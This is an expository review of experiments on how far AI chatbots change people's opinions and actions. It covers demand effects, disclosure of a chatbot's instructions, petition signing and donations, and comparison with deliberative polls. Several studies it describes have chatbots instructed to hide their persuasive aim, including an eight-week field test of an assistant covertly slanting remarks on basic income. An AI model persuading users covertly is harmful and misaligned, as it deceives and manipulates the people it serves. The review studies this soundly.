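A correlation of 0.94 doesn't prove that people's opinions are that stable, because Frantzi and colleagues' control participants had answered the same question shortly before and could have repeated their earlier answers. Someone who has changed her mind after talking to an AI may also repeat her earlier answer to avoid seeming fickle, which would make the AI look less persuasive than it is.

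To measure whether asking people beforehand changes the effect, researchers can ask a random half of the participants both before and after the conversation, ask the other half only afterwards, and compare the effects in the two halves. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in 2021 that researchers could largely dismiss this problem, and recommended asking people twice whenever possible. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of people fairly experienced at taking surveys. By January 2025, 88 publications had nevertheless cited the 2021 paper solely to justify asking twice.

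Frantzi and colleagues asked one question about feminism instead of several, so that participants wouldn't become attached to a position, and added questions about social media and climate change as distractions. However, relying on a single question makes it much harder to tell whether people still understand it in the same way.

### Reading the scale differently

Greta is harder to detect than Tom, because she is sincere and would give the same answer to anyone. Robert Golembiewski and two colleagues described her problem in 1976, in research on programmes for changing organisations. They distinguished three kinds of change in a questionnaire answer, which they called alpha, beta and gamma.

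Alpha change is real change, in which a person moves along a scale that keeps its meaning. In beta change, the person recalibrates the scale, so that 55 means what 40 meant before. In gamma change, the person redefines the concept. A man who used to think of a basic income as money for idlers may come to think of it as a wage for carers, so he is in effect rating a different policy.

Researchers can look for beta and gamma change if they ask several questions about one attitude. They assume that each answer follows a simple rule:

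answer = starting level + weight × attitude + noise.

Each statement has its own starting level and weight, and each person has an attitude. If the same levels and weights fit the answers before and after the conversation, the questions have measurement invariance, and researchers can compare the two sets of answers. If one statement's level has risen, people rate it higher than their other answers would predict, which suggests they have recalibrated it. If the weights have changed, or answers that used to rise and fall together no longer do, people have probably redefined the concept.

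Suppose a group rates three statements about a basic income, all with the same weight:

| Statement | Before | After a real change | After reading "support" differently | After reading the whole scale differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I support a basic income | 40 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| It would do more good than harm | 45 | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| I would pay more tax for it | 30 | 45 | 30 | 45 |

A researcher who asked only about support would see the same 15-point rise in every case. With three statements, the researcher can identify a new reading of "support", because the other two ratings don't move. But the researcher still can't distinguish a real change of opinion from a new reading of the whole scale, because all three ratings rise in both cases.

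To tell whether people changed their opinion or only how they use the rating scale, researchers need a question in fixed units, such as the one about a monthly sum. They can also describe an imaginary person who would try a basic income in one city first, and ask participants before and after the conversation to rate how strongly that person supports the policy. If a participant's rating rises from 50 to 65, they must be using the numbers differently, because the imaginary person hasn't changed.

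Redefinition is a serious possibility in the study by Frantzi and colleagues, which asked whether feminism had "not gone far enough" or "gone too far" and deliberately left the question open to interpretation. The AI reframed the participant's points in 98 per cent of the conversations. Someone who arrived thinking of quarrels on social media and left thinking of equal pay could answer differently without having changed her mind about either. The researchers asked only this one question, so they could not check whether this had happened.

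### Talking to a machine or to a person

Researchers can subtract the effect of chatting with an AI by using a control group that discusses an unrelated topic with it, but the answers may still reflect courtesy toward a partner who has just argued for something. If courtesy matters much, its effect should depend on whether people think the partner is a person.

Boissin and colleagues told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. They also varied how human the messages sounded. Neither made a significant difference. In the expert group, 45 per cent later described their partner in a way that showed they thought it was human, and 21 per cent suspected an AI. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

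Ballot and colleagues got a different result with 554 Americans and Britons recruited for their negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Confidence in a COVID-19 conspiracy theory fell by 7 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 points among those who thought their partner was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral, which may have made them more willing to listen, but they may also have been kinder to a trainee than to a machine.

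However, Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which left about 180 in that group. If those 87 hadn't moved at all, the average drop in the full group would have been just under 9 points, close to the AI group's 7. That assumption is extreme, but the people who believed the cover story may well have been more trusting in general.

Neither experiment can rule out an effect of wanting to please the researcher, since both groups could guess the aim equally well.

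### Telling people what the chatbot is for

If people change their answers to be helpful, they should change them more when the purpose of the conversation is explicit. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) came close to testing this in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The researchers gave the chatbot the most persuasive instructions from the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and told participants that the chatbot came from a campaign for the policy.

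One group received no further information. Another saw a prominent label identifying the AI. A third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, the method it would use and an order to conceal its aim. The chatbot was the same for everyone.

| What participants saw | Average movement toward the chatbot's position (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
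| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably made no difference because 98 to 99 per cent of each group already knew they had talked to an AI. Showing people the instructions halved the movement. Everyone talked to the chatbot, so the 12.6 points may include some drift, but the differences between the groups don't.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr favour resistance as the explanation. People who had seen the instructions were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them. They said they had argued back more in their heads, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and found the conversation more manipulative. They wrote slightly more messages than the group without any disclosure, so they hadn't lost interest. On this reading, the 12.6 points largely reflected sincere opinions, and the warning made people harder to convince.

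The same numbers could also reflect a change in how much pressure participants felt to answer a certain way. Those who didn't know about the chatbot's instructions may have moved their answers toward its position out of courtesy, because it seemed friendly and well informed. Those who knew it had been told to hide its aim may have felt they owed it no courtesy, and they did rate it 5 points colder. If so, about half of the 12.6 points was courtesy. The disclosure may also have changed what participants thought the researchers wanted. Someone who reads a warning before a conversation could easily conclude that the study is testing whether warnings work, and keep their answer the same to be helpful.

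The questions about arguing back can't settle this, because participants answered them after rating the policy again. Someone who had just reported little movement might say that she argued back because that would explain her rating. A better test would be to ask everyone about the policy a week later, in a survey that seemed unrelated to the first. If the missing 6 points came from courtesy, the groups should now give much the same answers. If the warning had made people resist, the group without it should still have moved further, after allowing for the usual fading of opinion change. Researchers could also borrow Mummolo and Peterson's method and tell some of the warned participants that the researchers expected the warning to fail.

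### Chatbots with no instruction to persuade

A study's aim is harder to guess when the chatbot isn't supposed to have an aim of its own. In Frantzi and colleagues' experiment, some people in the UK talked about feminism for about ten minutes with a version of GPT-4o that had no assigned position. Other versions were told to maintain either that feminism had not gone far enough or that it had gone too far, but no version was told to persuade.

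Compared with the control group, people who talked to the version without a position moved toward "not far enough" by 0.37 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The version assigned that view moved people toward it by 0.96 points, and the version assigned the opposite view moved them the other way by 0.38. Frantzi and colleagues suggest that the model has a leaning of its own, which makes it better at arguing for one side.

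The transcripts fit that explanation. The model introduced new evidence in 98 per cent of the conversations when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, and in 88 per cent when it argued the reverse. It engaged with the participant's own reasons in 85 per cent of the first set and 52 per cent of the second. If people had been echoing whichever view they heard, the two versions should have moved them about equally.

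But many people in Britain may feel that one answer about feminism is more respectable than the other, and a conversation may remind them of it. That would also produce a lopsided result, and it could produce the shift in the group whose chatbot had no position. The control participants spoke about feminism too, which should remove part of this effect from the comparison, but they spoke to a recorder that didn't answer. Frantzi and colleagues accept that social pressure and demand effects may have contributed. They also tested only one model on one topic, and the model's leaning might be different or absent on another topic.

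### Do people notice that they have moved?

People's own reports of whether the AI influenced them are a poor guide. In the spoken conversations, participants found the three versions of the chatbot about equally persuasive, although one had moved answers more than twice as far as either of the others. They found the chatbot more persuasive when it flattered them and avoided challenging them, but this behaviour had no detectable relationship with how far their opinions moved.

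Jiang and colleagues asked participants how similar their position and the chatbot's had been at the start and at the end. The researchers measured the gap between people and the standard chatbot as closing by 44 per cent of the scale's length (1.8 points on a five-point scale), while participants reported a change of 29 per cent (2.3 points on a nine-point scale). The chatbot moved more than the participants did, so they were mainly underestimating its shift toward them. One participant rated a message as persuasive and then argued more firmly for her original view.

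People aren't always wrong about how much a chatbot has persuaded them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a chatbot was less persuasive to participants who had been led to see it as politically biased. They also rated it as less persuasive, by 0.31 SD in the group that got the stronger treatment. But they may have been reporting their opinion of a source they saw as biased, rather than what they had noticed about their own views. Memory is unreliable even on much simpler matters. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 29.5 per cent of the people who saw no AI label remembered seeing one.

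Asking people whether they were influenced doesn't avoid demand effects either. Tom would probably say that the AI had persuaded him, because he thinks the researchers want to hear that. Greta would correctly say that it hadn't, even though her rating had gone up by 15 points. If Ruth gave the same answer as Greta, she would be wrong, but the researchers couldn't tell that from her reply.

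## Do people act on the new answer, and does it happen in everyday use?

People are poor judges of whether an AI has influenced them, so some researchers ask them to take an action instead of judging their own influence. Suppose the survey on a basic income ends with a link to a real petition for one. Tom raised his rating to please the researchers, which had no consequences for him. Signing would put his name to a policy he doesn't favour and bring him a campaign's emails, so he has a reason not to sign. Ruth, who has changed her position, has less reason to refuse. Asking for an action with consequences should therefore screen out some of the insincere answers.

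Asking people to sign a petition won't screen out all the insincere answers, and it will miss some sincere ones. Some people sign petitions just to end the conversation, and Tom may sign if he suspects that the researchers want signatures. Ruth may mean her answer but not sign because she already gets enough email. Someone who has supported a basic income for years may sign because nobody had asked her before, and her signature would count as an effect of the AI even though her view hasn't changed.

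An AI's advice can change what people do with little change in what they believe. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them talk to an AI about inflation for up to five minutes. Most asked about their own budgets, and the AI generally recommended cutting back. The advice changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but their explanations of inflation and understanding of economic concepts stayed largely the same. Costello and colleagues found the opposite when they had an AI argue for conspiracy theories. People believed the theories more, but the mock social media posts they wrote hardly changed.

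### Signing a real petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with British adults, one with 8,000 participants in September 2025 and one with 9,950 in March 2026. The researchers assigned each person one of eight real petitions, for example to protect trees or to let asylum seekers work. Participants rated their support for the petition, messaged an AI for about seven minutes and then rated their support again. The AI had instructions to get them to sign without revealing that aim. Control participants talked to an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

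Everyone then had the chance to sign the petition. To sign, they had to open a separate website, enter their full name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and press the button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. They also offered several ways to support the organisation financially.

| Action | Experiment | Effect compared with control |
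|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | September 2025 | 12.8 percentage points |
| Signing the petition | March 2026 | 19.7 percentage points |
| Leaving the money raised with the organisation instead of switching it to another charity | September 2025 | 11.3 percentage points |
| Directing a 25p charity payment to the organisation | March 2026 | 6.1 percentage points |
| Share of their own bonus donated | September 2025 | 4.9 percentage points |
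| Clicks in a dull task that earned money for the organisation, out of 100 | September 2025 | 2.3 clicks |

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects on signing were similar to or larger than those in earlier randomised experiments, including ones with face-to-face canvassers. The AI seems to have had less influence on how much money or effort people gave, although the outcomes have different units and can't be ranked exactly. The share of the bonus that people donated rose by 4.9 points, or 8p per person, from bonuses of between 50p and £4. Each click earned 3p, so the extra clicks were worth about 7p, and the effect on clicks was no longer distinguishable from chance when the child poverty petition was excluded.

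Signing wasn't private either. The researchers didn't store anyone's name, but participants could reasonably assume that the study would record whether they had signed. Some had also just told the AI that they would sign. One strategy in the March experiment led people from shared values to stated intentions and then to an explicit pledge. A person may keep a pledge to avoid looking unreliable, which is closer to what Kelman called compliance than to a change of belief.

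### Attitudes did not predict signatures

The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not collect the most signatures, so the signatures did not confirm the survey answers. In the September experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of AI model and instructions, and found a correlation of 0.05 between a combination's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing. The correlation across the eight strategies of the March experiment was 0.18, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

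Fifteen points in September and eight in March are very few for estimating a correlation. By the standard formula, the plausible ranges are about −0.47 to 0.55 for September and −0.60 to 0.79 for March, so these figures alone can't rule out a fairly strong link. How much people said they had learned provides better evidence. Even with so few points, combinations that people said taught them more clearly changed attitudes more, with correlations of 0.87 in September and 0.85 in March. The correlations between reported learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16, which show no such link.

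In the earlier attitude experiments, instructing a model to give plenty of facts worked best. In March, facts about the issue were again among the most effective approaches for changing attitudes, but they raised petition signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the AI choose freely among all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Every strategy increased signing, and the differences between them were fairly small. Their effects on support for the petition varied far more, from 0.02 to 0.25 SD.

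In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues separated participants who already supported their petition from everyone else, because a correlation between versions of an AI doesn't show which people signed. Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among people who had. Political scientists call this second effect mobilisation, as opposed to persuasion. Many of the extra signatures probably didn't require the AI to change anyone's mind.

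The petitions are good evidence that an AI can get people to act, but they do little to settle whether shifts on a survey scale are real. Someone who goes from mildly opposing a petition to supporting it may be sincere and still not care enough to fill in a form.

### Giving money away

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) includes a direct test with money. It compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a fundraising firm. The firm's team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and the researchers chose that charity to give the canvassers the best chance. Participants exchanged typed messages with a canvasser or with Claude for a median of ten minutes, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus.

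Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised donations by 17.2 per cent of the bonus, or about 17p per person. The canvassers raised them by 6.4 per cent of the bonus, with a plausible range extending to zero. More people donated after talking to the AI, and donors gave larger amounts. Canvassers might do better face to face, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may treat larger or recurring donations differently.

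If Tom thought the researchers wanted him to donate, he could easily give 17p to please them, especially from a bonus they had just handed him. But as in the contests with debaters, politeness can't easily explain why the AI did better than its human rivals, because they were asking for the same thing.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) reports a third donation experiment, in which participants discussed a donation with an AI adviser, discussed it with another person, or decided without advice. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and it did share more facts, but donations were about the same in all three groups. The results may differ from those of the other two experiments because of the task, since an adviser who encourages some people to give and others to keep their money could leave the average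 unchanged.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had a hidden aim

All these participants had agreed to a paid conversation about one cause. Velez and colleagues studied what effect a persuasive chatbot has when people use it for their own purposes. They built an assistant with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the assistant before the experiment began. In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

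| Group | People | During the next eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Assistant with a hidden instruction on basic income | Autumn |
| Overt persuasion | 632 | Ordinary assistant | Open argument against the person's view of a basic income |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary assistant | Autumn |

When a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation, the hidden instruction required the assistant to mention a basic income in passing and add a sentence or two against the participant's existing view. It was to do this at most once per conversation, and only where the remark would seem natural. Participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations on any topic.

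Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see a basic income mentioned, but after five weeks only a third had. They then gave all three groups an economic news story and suggested some economic questions on the home page. By the end, 60 per cent of the covert group had seen a mention. The researchers estimate that reaching that share without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks. The assistant brought up the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations.

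Everyone answered three questions about a basic income at the start of the final survey and again after the conversation embedded in it. Covert persuasion had moved attitudes by 0.034 SD (0.05 points on the five-point scale), with a plausible range from zero to 0.069 SD. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 SD.

### The effect per person reached

The figure of 0.034 SD is an average over the whole covert group, including people who never met the argument. Among those who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. (That is less than 60 per cent partly because the assistant sometimes mentioned a basic income without clearly taking its side.)

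Imagine 100 people in the covert group, of whom the instruction reached 51. If the other 49 were unaffected, the whole effect came from those 51, and their average change must have been

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD.

Velez and colleagues get 0.068 from their unrounded figures, or about 0.09 points on the five-point scale. The calculation assumes that the instruction worked only through conversations that argued the assigned side. If vaguer mentions also swayed people, the effect per person who heard a proper argument was even smaller. The calculation also assumes that the instruction didn't make anyone less likely to hear that argument, which seems safe.

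The tenfold gap has two parts. If everyone the argument reached in the covert group had moved as far as people did in the overt conversation, the covert group's average shift would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD. A factor of about two therefore comes from the argument missing half the group. The remaining factor of about five arises because people who heard the argument in the covert group moved less than people in the overt conversation.

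### A weak dose or polite answers?

One explanation for the factor of five is that the covert arguments were weak. The sentences that named a basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the overt one. The covert arguments were also asides, and someone who has asked how to budget for a new baby probably won't think much about a remark on national policy. When the assistant argued against a basic income, it often conceded the benefits first.

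Timing also matters, because people in the overt group answered the questions immediately, while those in the covert group might have read the argument weeks earlier. Among respondents who had a conversation suited to the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, Velez and colleagues found an effect per person reached of 0.14 SD, twice the figure for everyone. This comparison isn't randomised, since membership of the group depended on what people happened to discuss, but it fits the quick fading seen in other experiments.

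The side experiment on social media also suggests that the format matters. The chatbot hid its aim there too, but the researchers paid people to discuss the subject with it, and attitudes moved by 0.168 SD. Both groups had the same task and only the slant of the chatbot's replies differed, so a participant who wanted to please the researchers would have struggled to work out how to do so. Nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, the overall effect had shrunk to 0.03 SD. Agreement that scientists consider social media harmful recovered more slowly and was still about 0.1 SD lower at about eight weeks.

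Velez and colleagues used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the assistant would find an opening to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views changed no more. Perhaps the effects of brief asides don't accumulate, or they were too small for the experiment to detect a difference between the groups.

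The other explanation is that people like Tom inflate the overt figure. Participants could easily see the purpose of the overt conversation. They rated it 1.55 SD higher than the chat about autumn on whether the assistant was trying to persuade them, and they answered the same questions just before and just after it. The covert assistant scored only 0.13 SD higher than the ordinary one on the same rating. If some people change their answers to be helpful, they would do so mainly after the overt conversation, which would produce a gap much like the one observed.

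The design better supports exposure and dose as explanations. Velez and colleagues measured how many people the argument reached, and the transcripts show how little of it there was. They didn't vary how obvious the persuasion was while keeping the arguments the same. The overt conversation was more obvious, but it was also longer, more focused and more recent, so the difference of 0.29 SD between the two effects (0.36 and 0.068) can't be read as the amount of politeness in survey experiments.

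The researchers had planned to survey everyone again after four weeks, which would have shown how much of the 0.36 SD lasted beyond the conversation, but they cancelled this because the covert effect was so small. A better test would include the full 212 words in people's ordinary use of the assistant, then ask about a basic income in a survey with no visible link to the assistant.

### How often politics comes up

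Few conversations gave the assistant an opening to raise basic income, and the same was true of other political topics. On the researchers' platform, 1.8 per cent of conversations involved economic problems and 4.5 per cent involved everyday questions about money and work. Immigration came up in 0.3 per cent and abortion in 0.04 per cent. Only 0.7 per cent were about the November elections, even though the vote was approaching.

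People also rarely discuss elections with commercial chatbots, at least outside election week. In *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined, and 0.51 per cent were about elections or voting. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have one about elections roughly every 20 weeks. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01 per cent of all the conversations.

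Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses data from April and May 2026 and a narrower category, politics and public records. By that definition, politics made up about half a per cent of American conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3 per cent of these conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. The political share rose by about a fifth in states that held primaries in May, compared with states that voted later.

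According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10 per cent of American conversations with Claude on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5 per cent were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But requests for help with comparing the options or choosing between them were far more common when people asked about ballot measures or elections for judges.

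These figures cover only one company's chatbot and count conversations rather than people. A small share of conversations can still include a large number of voters, many of whom may have had only that one political conversation all year.

### What the small effect leaves open

Velez and colleagues list reasons their experiment could overstate the danger. They chose a policy on which few Americans have firm views, paid people to use the assistant, and added features that steered participants toward economics. They would expect opinions to move even less on a polarised issue. Their participants also leaned more Democratic and were more interested in politics than voters overall.

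Other features could make the experiment understate what a determined company might do. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained and added it to existing models rather than training a model to persuade. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks when the persuasion began, and knew the study might expose them to persuasive material.

A chatbot that pushed its views harder would be easier to catch. Even with the restrained version, participants found the assistant slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.11 SD. They used it about as much as the control group during the study, but they were paid to. Outsiders can also look for covert persuasion by repeatedly sending a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers shift. In May 2025, users soon noticed when Grok, the chatbot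 from Elon Musk's xAI, started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball.

Tadepalli finds no evidence so far that the persuasive power measured in studies has carried over to the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks being persuasive is the easy part for an AI, while getting people's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. The field experiment fits this account, because the argument didn't reach many people and had little effect on those it did reach.

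Small effects can still decide close elections. On the imaginary ballot about $1,500 a month, covert persuasion would have shifted the vote by an estimated 1 percentage point, with a plausible range from −1.6 to 3.7. That range includes zero, so the shift may not be real, but it also includes shifts large enough to matter. Even an effect that fades within a week could change the result if the persuasion happens in the last days of a campaign, because people would vote before it faded.

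Campaigns also benefit when people who already agree with them take action. The petition experiments suggest that an AI can get such people to act without changing their opinion, and a study that records only attitudes would not detect this effect.

Slanted answers may be most concerning when voters ask Claude about a judicial race. These voters raise the subject themselves, many will have no opinion yet, and they are about to act on the answer. Velez and colleagues found a small effect, but they tested unsolicited remarks about a policy that wasn't on anyone's ballot, so their result is weak evidence of how a slanted answer would affect these voters.

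## Do AI conversations move opinion as organised deliberation does?

A voter who asks Claude about a judicial race may change her mind because the answer was slanted, or because it told her something she needed to know. Her rating of the candidate could be the same in both cases. To tell good influence from bad, researchers need some idea of how opinions change under conditions that most people accept as fair. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes using deliberative polls for this. The study compared people's changes in opinion after talking with an AI to the changes among other people who had discussed the same proposals with fellow citizens in organised sessions.

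### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue given the time and information to consider it properly. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) describes the first one, in which 301 Britons met in Manchester in April 1994 to discuss crime. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has since held more than 150.

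The organisers of a deliberation first write specific proposals and a briefing with the arguments for and against each one. Advisers with opposing views check the briefing for accuracy and balance. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens before showing them the briefing. The sample then meets, usually for a long weekend, and the organisers assign people at random to small groups. A moderator who gives no opinion takes each group through the arguments, and the group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, participants answer the same survey questions again. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without reading the briefing or joining a discussion.

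Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, explain why they treat the second set of answers as considered opinions. One person's opinion among millions changes almost nothing, so people have little reason to study a policy. In a group of about a dozen, each opinion counts for more. Members also expect to justify what they say, and the psychologist Ziva Kunda concluded that this makes people try harder to be accurate. The group never votes or seeks a consensus, and everyone fills in the last questionnaire in confidence, which should discourage what Kelman called compliance. Zaller and Feldman's theory suggests that it also matters that participants answer with arguments from both sides fresh in their minds, whereas Omar had just spent ten minutes hearing one side.

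People can think an opinion through without changing it. A passage quoted in *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions*, by the British public participation charity Involve, proposes a "deliberative discount" for views that people have hardly thought about. The discount no longer applies if people still hold the same view after serious deliberation. But a before-and-after comparison can't distinguish these people from people who paid no attention.

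### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States travelled to Dallas for an event called America in One Room. From Thursday to Sunday they met in groups of about 13 to discuss 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. All but three stayed to the end. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions as the participants at about the same times.

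Fishkin and colleagues focus on 26 proposals that split the parties sharply, with most Democrats on one side and most Republicans on the other. The table shows average ratings for five of them, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
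| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn child | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.08 → 7.94 | 3.49 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. Compared with the control group, which hardly changed, they moved significantly closer on 20, including the trade agreement, which both parties ended up favouring. Democrats' ratings of the Republican Party rose by 13 points on a 100-point warmth scale, and Republicans' ratings of the Democratic Party by 14.

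People who started at 0 or 10 also moved toward each other on all 26 proposals. Regression to the mean would produce some of that movement, but Fishkin and colleagues found that these people moved significantly further than controls who started at the same extremes.

According to *Can deliberation have lasting effects* (2024), participants differed significantly from the control group in how they voted a year after the weekend of deliberation, but other effects had faded.

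### What the control group can't rule out

Fishkin invented the method, and he and his colleagues did much of the research supporting it. Critics have asked what the before-and-after change consists of.

The controls in the Dallas study only answered the two questionnaires, so comparing deliberators with them can't separate the effect of the discussions from that of the rest of the weekend, including the attention of journalists and academics who visibly hoped that people would listen to one another. Confidential questionnaires protect participants from their group's disapproval, but the organisers still read the answers, and participants could have answered to please them. In some polls the two groups also received very different rewards. In a 2004 online poll, deliberators who already had a computer were offered $200 and controls $40.

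Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*, used a better comparison. Participants in New Haven, Connecticut, discussed two local issues, an airport expansion and the sharing of tax revenue between towns. Half began with each issue, and everyone answered the questions again between the two discussions. At that point both halves had accepted the same invitation and sat in the same kind of room, so each could serve as a control group for the other. Researchers who study AI could copy this design by having everyone discuss two policies with the same chatbot in a random order.

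The briefing is also open to criticism, because the choice of what goes into it can favour one side even if every sentence is accurate. In Dallas, participants became markedly more sympathetic to immigrants and refugees, although the organisers had tried to balance the material. But Democrats also lost much of their enthusiasm for the higher minimum wage and the savings bond after hearing about the national debt and regional differences in living costs. A briefing with a consistent political slant would be unlikely to produce both results, though it could still have leaned left on one topic and right on another.

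### Discussion or information?

If people change their minds because of what they read, handing out the briefing booklet would have the same effect as a deliberative poll for less money. Fishkin and colleagues reply, citing the New Haven study and one other, that people who received only information showed little or no change of opinion in experiments that separated the poll's components.

Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, looked for the cause of opinion change in the discussions themselves. In the 2004 online poll, Americans talked about the Iraq war, trade and the economy over an audio link. Coders read the transcripts of 15 groups, with 264 participants in total, and rated how well speakers justified each statement, using part of the Discourse Quality Index, a scheme developed for parliamentary debates. They also recorded whether the speaker was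 answering a particular person or addressing the whole group. Speakers gave some justification for about 90 per cent of the statements aimed at one person, compared with 69 per cent of those aimed at the group.

Participants moved toward the members who had argued with them directly. On all four issues that Westwood could test, each justified argument a participant received from a more liberal member was associated with a shift of 0.2 to 0.3 points in the liberal direction on a five-point scale. Arguments from more conservative members had a smaller effect, on three of the four issues. How much participants had learned, measured by factual questions, did not predict how far they moved.

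Nobody assigned those arguments at random, so people who were open to persuasion may have attracted more of them. Westwood also assumed that liberals made liberal arguments, after checking only a sample of statements. Iraq and free trade were familiar subjects in 2004, and people might depend more on new information when discussing obscure ones.

Other studies have tested explanations for the change without finding one that works. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders, 2012) examined a poll held before the 2009 European elections, in which participants became more liberal on immigration, greener and more pro-European than a control group. Sanders considered an unrepresentative sample, gains in knowledge, the quality of discussion, pressure to conform within groups and the influence of others at the event as explanations, and found none satisfactory. In *Citizen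 participation in a deliberative poll* (2007), on a proposed bill of rights in Australia, neither exposure to information nor fair treatment predicted attitude change. Making people state reasons doesn't seem to be enough either. In the experiments in *Does reason giving affect political attitudes*, having people justify their political attitudes had no appreciable effect on how stable, consistent or polarised those attitudes were.

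In *Deliberative distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) examined 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue from 21 deliberative polls and found no routine tendency for groups to converge on one view, become more extreme or adopt the opinions of their socially advantaged members. This is evidence against explaining opinion change in deliberation by these group effects.

### Counting who changed places

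Sturgis, Roberts and Allum (2005), in *A different take on the deliberative poll*, complained that researchers had studied almost nothing except how many people supported each policy before and after deliberation. They went back to five British polls from the 1990s to examine constraint, Converse's term for how closely a person's attitudes fit together. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, examined whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom, which averages also conceal.

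Suppose five people rate a basic income from 0 to 10 before and after a discussion. The table gives two possible outcomes.

| | Before | After, first outcome | After, second outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Cleo | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Dev | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Ed | 9 | 7 | 6 |

The average is 5 throughout, and both outcomes contain the same five ratings, so the spread of opinion shrinks equally. In the first outcome, everyone has moved halfway to the average, which could happen if people drifted toward the middle to avoid an argument. In the second, Ana now likes the policy more than Dev does, and Cleo now likes it more than Ed does, presumably because some of them heard something that changed how they see it.

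Goyal and colleagues call this reshuffling opinion mixing, and measure it with a statistic called Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

Five people make ten pairs. In the first outcome, every pair keeps its order, so tau is (10 − 0)/10 = 1. In the second, four pairs reverse their order: Ana and Ben, Ana and Dev, Cleo and Dev, and Cleo and Ed. The other six keep theirs, so tau is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. Moving everybody up by the same number of points, however many, would leave tau at 1.

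Real participants often give the same rating as one another, so Goyal and colleagues add a tiny random number to each person's rating, using the same number before and after. Two people who tie both times then keep their order and don't count as having swapped.

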